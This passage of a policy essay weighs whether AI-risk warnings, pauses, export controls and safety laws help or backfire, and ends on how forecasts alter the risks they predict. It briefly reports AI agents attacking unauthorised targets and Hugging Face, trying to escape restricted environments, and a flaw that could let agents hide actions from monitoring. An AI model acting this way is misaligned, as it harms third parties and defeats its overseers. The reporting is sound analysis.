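Abiri cites a chatbot ranking as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on that ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap may have widened since. On a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open model. Even a short lead would matter a great deal if a few months were enough to leave every rival behind, as Bostrom thought possible. Abiri accepts that the value of a temporary lead depends on what a country can do with it.

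His evidence that rules need not slow AI down is weaker. IBM reported that new data standards cut the time it took to clear data for use by about 60%, but this is IBM's own figure for a programme it chose to adopt. The investors who wanted clearer regulation were surveyed about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Other evidence comes from cars, banking and medicines. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, which shows that a government can speed up a slow review, but not that a review takes less time than no review.

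China is the more relevant comparison because advocates of deregulation cite it. Abiri shows that Chinese companies do face regulatory obstacles, contrary to what these advocates say. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and Baidu reportedly had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed their assessment. But China also dropped a stricter licensing requirement from the draft rules, possibly to help its companies compete. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, since officials there don't publicly debate their reasons.

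The argument that regulation helps China has also failed to persuade some important audiences. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many senators wanted to beat China and still voted to let their states pass laws on matters such as child safety.

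### The renamed institutes

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its international summit on AI risk. The institute planned to test advanced models for abilities useful in weapons and cyberattacks, harmful effects on society, weak safeguards, and signs that people could lose control of the models.

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Politico's headline presented the change as Britain following Vance's lead. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.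 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

For people worried about losing control of AI, Kyle was mostly right. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million programme of alignment research. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, it reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run before release and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked unauthorised targets by tampering with software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. People who warn about AI wanted a safety institute to produce this sort of finding. People mainly concerned about harms such as a welfare office using biased software have lost more from the change.

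The American institute changed further on 3 June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for abilities related to hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, but it would also resist foreign rules it considered burdensome to American companies. That September it reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to obey malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The finding is useful, but an agency that promotes American AI has less reason to publicize similar faults in American models.

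These changes crowded out some kinds of caution and preserved others. Both governments had set up the institutes largely in response to warnings about advanced AI. A security institute that tests for loss of control is probably still an improvement over what would exist if nobody had given those warnings.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is the clearest official statement that speed should come before caution. In it, Pete Hegseth told his department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment. He listed slow testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, and ordered that new AI contracts permit any lawful use. If he meant "alignment" as AI researchers use the word, he had heard of the danger and judged delay to be worse. Khlaaf and Myers West had no official document of this kind to cite when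 they predicted that an arms race would weaken military safety standards. The strategy is only an instruction, however, and the department could have kept much of its testing in practice.

The contract clause led to the confrontation with Anthropic, which already supplied AI to the military and would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law and military commanders should determine how a weapon is used, and that a supplier should not have a veto. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Anthropic challenged this in court.

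OpenAI said its own contract with the Pentagon kept similar limits. Marcus calls that contract weak and full of loopholes.

Here an American company asked for limits on its own product, and the government treated the company much like a foreign threat, which is close to what Abiri feared. But the dispute also complicates Khlaaf and Myers West's argument that elected governments, not technologists, should decide which risks are acceptable, because the company was more cautious than the government. Starr's division of labour protects the public only if officials want to know about the risks and legislators can find out what those officials decided. Congress could have settled the matter by writing rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons into law instead of leaving them to a contract negotiation.

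Warnings about AGI probably did not cause this. A defence secretary who wanted no restrictions from his suppliers would have objected to Anthropic's terms even if he thought Claude was ordinary office software. Anthropic's refusal is easier to trace to the warnings, because people worried about AI founded the company.

### Testing, theft and restricted access

Security officials can also make AI safer. They have money, experts on weapons and hacking, and the power to keep truly dangerous information secret. A government laboratory can check whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, which an independent researcher can't easily do. Calling this work "security" may also have helped the US AI testing office survive under the Trump administration.

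Protection against theft is another benefit. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the entire model and can train away its safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protection of Claude Opus 4, partly by limiting how much data could leave the systems that held the weights. Aschenbrenner wrote that the scenario that most kept him up at night was China stealing such a model just before AI began to improve itself rapidly. People who fear AI more than they fear China also have good reason to prevent theft, because a stolen model could end up with someone less careful. Fear of theft also gives the model's owner another reason to hurry.

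A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed in September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its own safety framework. As with Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI did not offer everyone the full model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its complete cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI gave up some sales by doing this, while its rivals were close behind.

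But restricting access also restricts scrutiny, because independent researchers cannot look for faults in capabilities they are not allowed to use, and OpenAI chooses most of the people who are. The British tests of Astra suggest a reasonable compromise, in which a public body gets the unrestricted model, withholds the dangerous details and publishes what went wrong. This works only if the body is willing to embarrass a company that its government may want to attract.

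The security approach works best when the danger resembles an enemy attack, such as the theft of a model or a terrorist's use of a laboratory. It is less suited to accidents with a country's own systems, because the people responsible for preventing them are also under pressure to deploy the systems quickly. Loss of control falls in between. An AI agent that breaks into other people's computers looks like an intruder, which may be why security institutes have taken loss of control seriously.

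### Do extinction warnings displace present harms?

Critics such as Marcus say that dramatic warnings distract from harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that described AI as a potential catastrophe, as a source of present problems such as bias, or as beneficial. They then asked how worried people were about various risks.

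Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. The sample was large enough that a big distraction effect would probably have shown up, so the simplest version of the criticism looks wrong.

The experiments measured how people felt soon after reading a few headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and survey respondents can say that two things are both worrying without giving anything up. Hoes and Gilardi did not test stories about a race with China. To find out whether such stories crowd out caution, researchers would need to show them to people and then ask about specific safety rules, including rules that would delay an American model.

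Unlike survey participants, legislators and agencies have limited time and staff, so they have to choose which risks to work on. The British government made such a choice when it told its institute to concentrate on security and leave bias alone, though public concern about bias may not have fallen.

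## When pauses, rules and export controls might backfire

A warning can also backfire when people do what the warner asked. Many people who fear AI want developers to pause training more powerful models. Many also support AI safety laws, and some want to keep advanced chips from China. Critics have described how each of these measures could be more dangerous than doing nothing.

### What piles up during a pause

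If governments banned larger training runs but let factories keep making chips, companies would accumulate computing power that they could not yet use for training, and researchers would keep finding better methods in small experiments. Once the ban ended, a company could use both at once. People at OpenAI gave this problem, called a hardware overhang, as a reason for moving early. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to sudden jumps in capability of this kind, because they leave people little time to find and correct a fault.

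Suppose that each year computing power doubles and better methods double what developers can do with it, so progress normally amounts to two doublings a year. Governments then stop large training runs for two years. Methods improve at half their usual rate during that time because researchers can only test them on a small scale.

| Policy | Computing power after two years | Gain from better methods | Sudden gain when the pause ends | Delay compared with no pause |
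|---|---|---|---|---|
| no pause | 4 times | 4 times | none | none |
| pause on training alone | 4 times | 2 times | 8 times (three doublings) | 6 months |
| pause that also freezes the supply of chips | unchanged | 2 times | 2 times (one doubling) | 18 months |

The two-year pause on training alone delays AI by only six months. When it ends, eighteen months of ordinary progress arrive as fast as a company can finish a training run. Freezing the supply of chips as well lengthens the delay to eighteen months and reduces the sudden progress afterward to six months' worth.

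Even the worse pause doesn't make any level of AI arrive earlier. It does harm only if what people would have learned about safety by watching AI improve gradually outweighs what they gain from the delay and from two years of work on existing models. A reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power, which requires a doubling every six months. *AI pause will likely backfire* assumes a doubling every two and a half years, which gives only about 2.3 times as much. *Against argument from overhang risk* distinguishes the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful from the claim that it would make a pause less helpful. The second claim is much easier to defend.

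There is little historical evidence that pauses lead to a large jump in progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external caused a pause and progress then caught up rapidly. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then someone put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose quickly for two years without quite reaching its old trend.

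AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and students move to other fields, and suppliers improve an input more slowly when a major customer stops buying it. The last reason applies well to AI because AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, whereas builders of record-breaking cars bought almost no jet engines. But these reasons fit a ban lasting years better than a company's delay of a few weeks, which doesn't drive investors or students away.

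Some newer proposals try to address the overhang directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes capping the computing power used in training, tracking chips, and restricting research into better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on a similar plan. Tracking chips wouldn't stop companies from accumulating them, but it would let governments raise the cap in small steps. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that politicians are unlikely to manage this carefully, and warns that a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny. Under the proposed agreement, inspectors could watch data centres instead of people, because leading developers need thousands of expensive, specialized chips. This would work less well as chips got cheaper.

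A pause also limits what safety researchers can study. *AI pause will likely backfire* points to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no general-purpose system to test and, it argues, produced mostly theories that proved useless. This objection was stronger in 2023, when, according to the essay, developers already aligned GPT-4 "pretty well". In 2026 researchers have agents that break into other companies' computers, so they would still have plenty of misbehaviour to study during a pause.

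### Rivals who keep going

A pause gives anyone who does not join it time to catch up. *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that the researchers who care least about safety would move to countries without a pause, and that those countries would use the pause to get ahead. This would raise the risk only if those countries were close behind, less careful, and able to advance without a leader to copy.

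*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If that share started at 41%, the follower would need 7.6 months.

In the same example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. If only the leader pauses, spending the first 12 months on safety work, the chance falls to 29%. A rule that caps the leader's monthly risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe to 97%, even though it lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. The cap slows the leader mostly toward the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets a less careful rival catch up. The inputs come from a scenario rather than data, and the results assume that whoever finishes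 first can end the danger from the other. But they suggest that the timing of a one-country slowdown can matter as much as its length.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. One way they follow it is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead, but ChinaTalk thinks it probably would not eliminate it, since each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

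A pause that both countries join avoids this problem at first, but it returns as they stockpile chips. In Gan's example, a country that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the paused leader. A country that starts cheating two years in needs less than six, because it has more computing power by then. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months this costs more than either country would pay. Halving the cost of inspection keeps the agreement going until about month 32. Slower growth in computing power would also help, which is another reason to limit chips as well as training.

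### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter that Tallinn and Musk signed in March 2023. The letter called for a six-month pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies would not agree. It also called for tracking large concentrations of computing power, but not for limiting them. More than 30,000 people signed it.

No leading company seems to have paused because of the letter. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticized the letter, and nothing suggests it had changed his plans. The same month, Google merged its two main AI laboratories to move faster in response to ChatGPT.

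The letter is therefore no evidence on whether pauses backfire. It could still have done harm by alerting governments and investors to how powerful AI might become. But it appeared two weeks after the launch of GPT-4, which was much stronger publicity for AI's potential.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They said competition put each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Within months, two companies nevertheless slowed some of their work on their own.

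| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | some reinforcement learning on its latest models | two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | training and evaluation of its most capable models | less than two weeks, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | pretraining of its next leading model | at least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI was responding to accidents more than to warnings. The August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the September one came after a research model got limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the time to block internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had found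 other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Neither group had verified OpenAI's repairs.

Between these two pauses, on 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards and international coordination on the speed of progress. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it, but International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted that their companies kept releasing products.

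In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he rejected a complete halt to AI development, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would get ahead. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety-related work and training sensitive models on isolated computers. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, which would recover some of the lost time.

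Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something.

The delay is too short to create much of an overhang. If Anthropic's computing power doubles every six months, the general rate Gan assumes, it grows by about 17% in six weeks. Anthropic's possible loss of ground to competitors is more serious. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so it now makes about as much progress on them in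 six weeks as it used to make in twelve.

By early December there was little sign that either company's rivals had gained much. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively, but OpenAI did not give a figure. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, though he found it less useful than its predecessor in several ways. Google reportedly released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It must have started work on them well before OpenAI paused, so their release doesn't show that Google benefited from the pause.

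Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* cites spending data on about 120,000 companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic. At the start of 2026, Anthropic received three-quarters of what they spent on the two, but by September the split was roughly even. OpenAI gained share despite its August pause. Customers mentioned lower prices, and some disliked the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Caution may therefore have lost Anthropic some business, but this would have been because of restrictions on a released product, since Anthropic had not yet delayed any training.

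Anthropic's share price rose by almost 16% on the day of Amodei's second essay. The rise may have had little to do with the essay, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that investors saw six weeks as a disaster. The effect on Anthropic's technical position will not be clear until its next model can be compared with its rivals'.

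### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. People worried about AI might favor the controls because a longer American lead could make it safer for American companies to slow down. The controls could backfire if they pushed China to build a chip industry that the United States could not restrict or monitor, or if they made the two governments too suspicious of each other to agree on limits.

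China does have much less computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Domestic production could not close that gap quickly. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the US export-control agency, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. But American companies also have far more money, so it is unclear how much of the gap the controls caused.

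Figures on self-sufficiency are just as ambiguous. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. American controls caused much of this, but Chinese regulators had reportedly also told companies to stop buying some chips that Nvidia could still sell. A year later Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200s they could buy under licence. If Beijing is now turning down American chips, relaxing the controls may not stop its drive for self-sufficiency. That drive also predates the controls, as the "Made in China 2025" plan set targets for domestic chips in 2015. The controls probably made it more urgent, but nobody knows by how much.

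Controls on chips may also slow a rival less than limiting the spread of ideas would. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the 12 it needs to catch up, while halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's ideas adds 2.9 months. A Chinese company short of chips has good reason to copy other companies' models. ChinaTalk describes one campaign in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have since cut such harvesting by 90 to 99%. Gan's calculation doesn't account for the effect critics worry about most, which is that controls might make a rival try harder.

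The evidence of distrust is clearer. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare-earth minerals, and the two sides suspended both measures only after Trump and Xi met at the end of October. The dispute was mainly about trade, though, and the two governments still agreed the following May to start talks on AI.

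Which of these effects is larger depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it is only a few years away, China has little time to replace the chips it cannot buy, and the controls mostly slow China down. If it is 15 years away, a separate Chinese chip industry would matter more, partly because any agreement to limit AI would depend on counting chips that China made for itself.

### Backlash against AI laws

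Pushing for a strict AI law may provoke an industry to organize against it. This raises the risk only if the opposition then blocks rules that would otherwise have passed.

The best-known case is California's SB 1047, which would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to guard against catastrophic harms and be able to shut the model down. A group affiliated with the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and some critics dismissed the dangers as science fiction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

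In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. In December 2025, after the Senate had refused to ban state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit can discourage legislatures from passing them.

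The backlash has weakened AI laws more than it has prevented them. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out much of what companies disliked most in SB 1047, but without the campaign for that bill, California might well have had no such law. New York's governor signed a version of Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Reuters reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules, although these could replace stricter state ones.

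On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor may still find problems that a company would have missed or hidden. But the accord could increase risk if Congress treats it as a reason not to legislate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote two months later that only law could ensure that companies complied widely.

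Slowdowns and rules could also help the largest companies. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics worry a slowdown could consolidate the largest companies' power just as others are trying to catch up. SB 53 avoids some of this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Much of the opposition would probably have appeared whatever the reason for regulating AI. Trump's order singled out a Colorado law about discrimination by algorithms, not extinction. The European Union has postponed its rules for AI in areas such as hiring and credit until December 2027 or later, after companies complained about the burden. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a group that cryptocurrency companies had used to spend more than $100 million on the 2024 elections, though their industry had faced no warnings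 about extinction.

The warnings probably affected whom the industry attacked and how. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. That charge works only against people who have issued frightening warnings, and works better when they also own an AI company.

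## How a forecast should treat a response that may help or harm

Lowering a gloomy forecast of AI risk to correct for Schubert's sleepwalk bias makes sense only if people's response will reduce that risk. A response can also increase the risk, so a forecaster needs to estimate how likely each possible response is and how large the risk would be after it.

### Adding up the responses

To do this, list the possible responses so that exactly one of them will happen. Multiply the chance of each by the risk of catastrophe if it happens, then add up the results. If response 1 has probability q₁ and leaves a risk of r₁, and so on, the forecast is

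R = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ.

The following example uses invented numbers, as do the other worked examples below. Suppose the risk is 20% if people carry on as before.

| What people do | Chance | Risk if they do it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry on as before | 40% | 20% | 8 points |
| agree to test AI and slow down when it fails | 35% | 10% | 3.5 points |
| start a race between governments | 25% | 40% | 10 points |

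The total is 21.5%, slightly above 20% even though the helpful response is more likely than the harmful one, because a race adds more risk than testing removes. A forecaster who expected a strong reaction with 60% probability, and assumed that any strong reaction would halve the risk, would have got 14%.

Responses also come in combinations. If a government funds safety research and races to build AI at the same time, that combination needs its own row. Two yes-or-no responses make four rows and ten make 1,024, so a forecaster has to pick the few combinations that matter most.

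### Odds and percentage points

Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether a response will help or harm, and thinks its effect would be equally strong either way. Whether the forecast should stay the same depends on what "equally strong" means.

One way to measure the strength of a response is by how much it changes the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4. If a helpful response divides the odds by three, they become 1 to 12, a risk of 7.7%. If a harmful one multiplies them by three, they become 3 to 4, a risk of 42.9%. A response with an even chance of helping or harming therefore raises the forecast to the average of the two risks, 25.3%, an increase of more than five percentage points. It would need a 65% chance of helping to keep the forecast at 20%.

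This happens because a 20% risk can fall by at most 20 percentage points but can rise by 80. If the risk starts at 80%, it can fall further than it can rise, so the same response lowers the average risk.

| Risk with no response | If the response helps | If it harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 42.9% | 25.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 57.1% | 92.3% | 74.7% |

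On this scale, uncertainty about the response moves optimists' and pessimists' forecasts toward 50%. If the response instead adds or subtracts ten percentage points, a 20% risk becomes 30% or 10%, and the average stays at 20%.

The scale should depend on how the response works. In the earlier example about worried founders, each year of preparation lowered the risk by one percentage point. A response equally likely to add a year of preparation or remove one would leave the average risk unchanged, so percentage points are the right scale.

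Odds are a better fit if catastrophe depends on whether alignment is harder than people have prepared for. Suppose nobody knows how hard it is, but middling difficulties are more likely than extreme ones. At a 20% risk, people have already prepared for most of the likely difficulties, so losing some preparation raises the risk more than adding the same amount lowers it. If the difficulty follows a logistic distribution, a common bell-shaped curve, each equal increase in preparation divides the odds of catastrophe by the same factor.

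Some responses change the number of chances for something to go wrong. If each deployment carries an independent 20% risk, a response that leads to three deployments instead of one raises the total risk from 20% to 49% (1 − 0.8³).

The scale hardly matters for small effects. If the response multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5 instead of three, the average risk from a 20% baseline is 20.8%. A forecaster who is unsure about the scale can imagine a particular treaty that works and a particular race that starts, estimate the risk in each case, and use those two estimates in the calculation.

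### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

A published forecast can itself provoke a response. If a respected panel announces a 40% risk of catastrophe and governments act on it, the risk may no longer be 40%. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because a public prediction can negate itself, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025).

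Two papers from 1954 found conditions under which a forecaster can allow for people's reactions and still be right. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, used the market for an ordinary commodity as its example. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls.

Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the actual risk once people have reacted to it. The forecast is accurate if R(p) = p, in which case p is called a fixed point of R. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that a fixed point must exist if R is bounded, as every probability is, and continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. If the forecast is 0%, the actual risk cannot be lower than the forecast, and if it is 100%, the actual risk cannot be higher. Because R has no jumps, the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

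If forecasts of disaster make people more careful, the risk might be R = 0.4 − 0.5p, where p is the forecast. The forecast is accurate when R equals p, so 1.5p = 0.4 and the accurate forecast is 26.7%. If such forecasts make people race instead, the risk might be R = 0.1 + 0.5p. Then 0.5p = 0.1, and the accurate forecast is 20%.

| Published forecast | Actual risk if people become careful | Actual risk if people race |
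|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 10% |
| 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 26.7% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 60% | 10% | 40% |

A forecaster who ignored these reactions would publish 40% in the first case, but the risk after publication would be 20%. In the second case, the forecaster would publish 10%, but the risk would be 15%.

If publishing a higher forecast raises the actual risk steeply enough, several different forecasts can be accurate. Suppose governments stay calm when the published risk is 20% or less, and the actual risk is then 10%. When the published risk is 40% or more, they race, and the actual risk is 50%. In between, each extra point in the forecast adds two points to the actual risk. Forecasts of 10%, 30% and 50% are then all accurate, but the 30% forecast is unstable because small errors grow with each update. If a forecaster publishes 31%, the risk becomes 32%, and repeated updates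 raise it to 34%, 38%, 46% and finally 50%. If the forecaster starts at 29%, the updates lower it to 10%. A forecaster who publishes 50% will be right, but will be partly responsible for the risk being that high.

In Palacio-Vera's model, whether a forecast defeats or fulfils itself depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded are hermits, while depositors who join a run on a bank are trackers. In the case of AI, a donor who pays for safety research because they expect nobody else to is a hermit, and a government that races because it expects its rival to race is a tracker. When there are enough hermits, people's expectations tend to prove wrong because people act on them. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public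 forecast can come true even when the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome privately.

### Why the right number may be hard to find

The proof shows that an accurate forecast exists, but not how to find it. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster must know the whole curve R, including how much people will believe the forecast. Nobody has measured such a curve for AI risk. The curve would also depend on what people heard along with the number, since a warning can convey that AI is powerful as well as dangerous.

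A response that begins suddenly at some threshold can also make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose a government would introduce strict controls if the published risk reached 30%. The actual risk would be 10% with the controls and 40% without them, so no single published number would be accurate. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of someone who wants to prove your prediction of their half-marathon time wrong, but thinks such cases are unlike forecasts of, say, global warming. More generally, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

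Machine-learning researchers have returned to this subject because banks, hospitals and schools act on predictions made by software. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They worked out conditions that guarantee a system will stabilize when developers keep retraining it on the results of its own predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends these guarantees to many more cases.

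Perdomo showed in 2025 that forecasters can handle even sudden jumps if they choose among forecasts at random. In the 30% example, a forecaster could publish 30% a third of the time and 29.9% the rest of the time. The risk would then average 30%, and the forecasts would average almost the same.

All of these methods rely on many outcomes, but extinction can happen at most once. A forecaster can still estimate part of the curve from smaller events, for example by checking whether spending on safety or on larger models rose after earlier forecasts.

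An accurate forecast can also be a bad one to publish. Perdomo stresses that a forecast can match the outcome it helps to produce even though a different forecast would have led to a better one. In the first example above, publishing 60% leaves a risk of only 10%, while the accurate forecast leaves 26.7%. This supports exaggeration only if people would go on believing forecasters who exaggerate. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists face this temptation. According to the paper, they are often less conservative in the popular media than in their papers because they worry that a forecast that allowed for society's efforts would weaken those efforts.

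Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't remove the temptation. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters normally get the best expected score by saying what they believe. But according to a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, someone who can influence the outcome also gains by making it easier to predict. One common penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the racing example, the expected penalty is 0.16 for the accurate forecast of 20% but only 0.10 for a forecast of zero, even though the risk is then 10%. In the careful example, a forecast of 32.5% gets the best expected score, but the actual risk is then about 24%.

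Most individual forecasts of AI risk probably change the risk too little for their effect to matter. If the risk is 20% without a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers it by 0.02 points, the accurate forecast is 19.6%. This effect matters more for a government's official estimate or a view that most experts share.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Some people treat the effects they can't predict as noise and assume that the good and bad ones cancel out. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a case where this reasoning works from one where it doesn't.

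Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can affect when they conceive a child and therefore which child they have. That child might be the ancestor of a murderous dictator, but it is just as plausible that not helping her would lead to one. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that we should give such opposite possibilities equal probability, so they don't change the expected value of helping.

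The actual effects will not cancel out. If many independent effects are each equally likely to be good or bad, their total tends to move further from zero as their number grows, with a hundred times as many effects typically producing a total about ten times as large. Greaves argues only that we have no reason to expect this total to favour one choice over the other.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to think that one action would have systematically better unforeseen consequences than another, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we don't have to give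 them equal weight.

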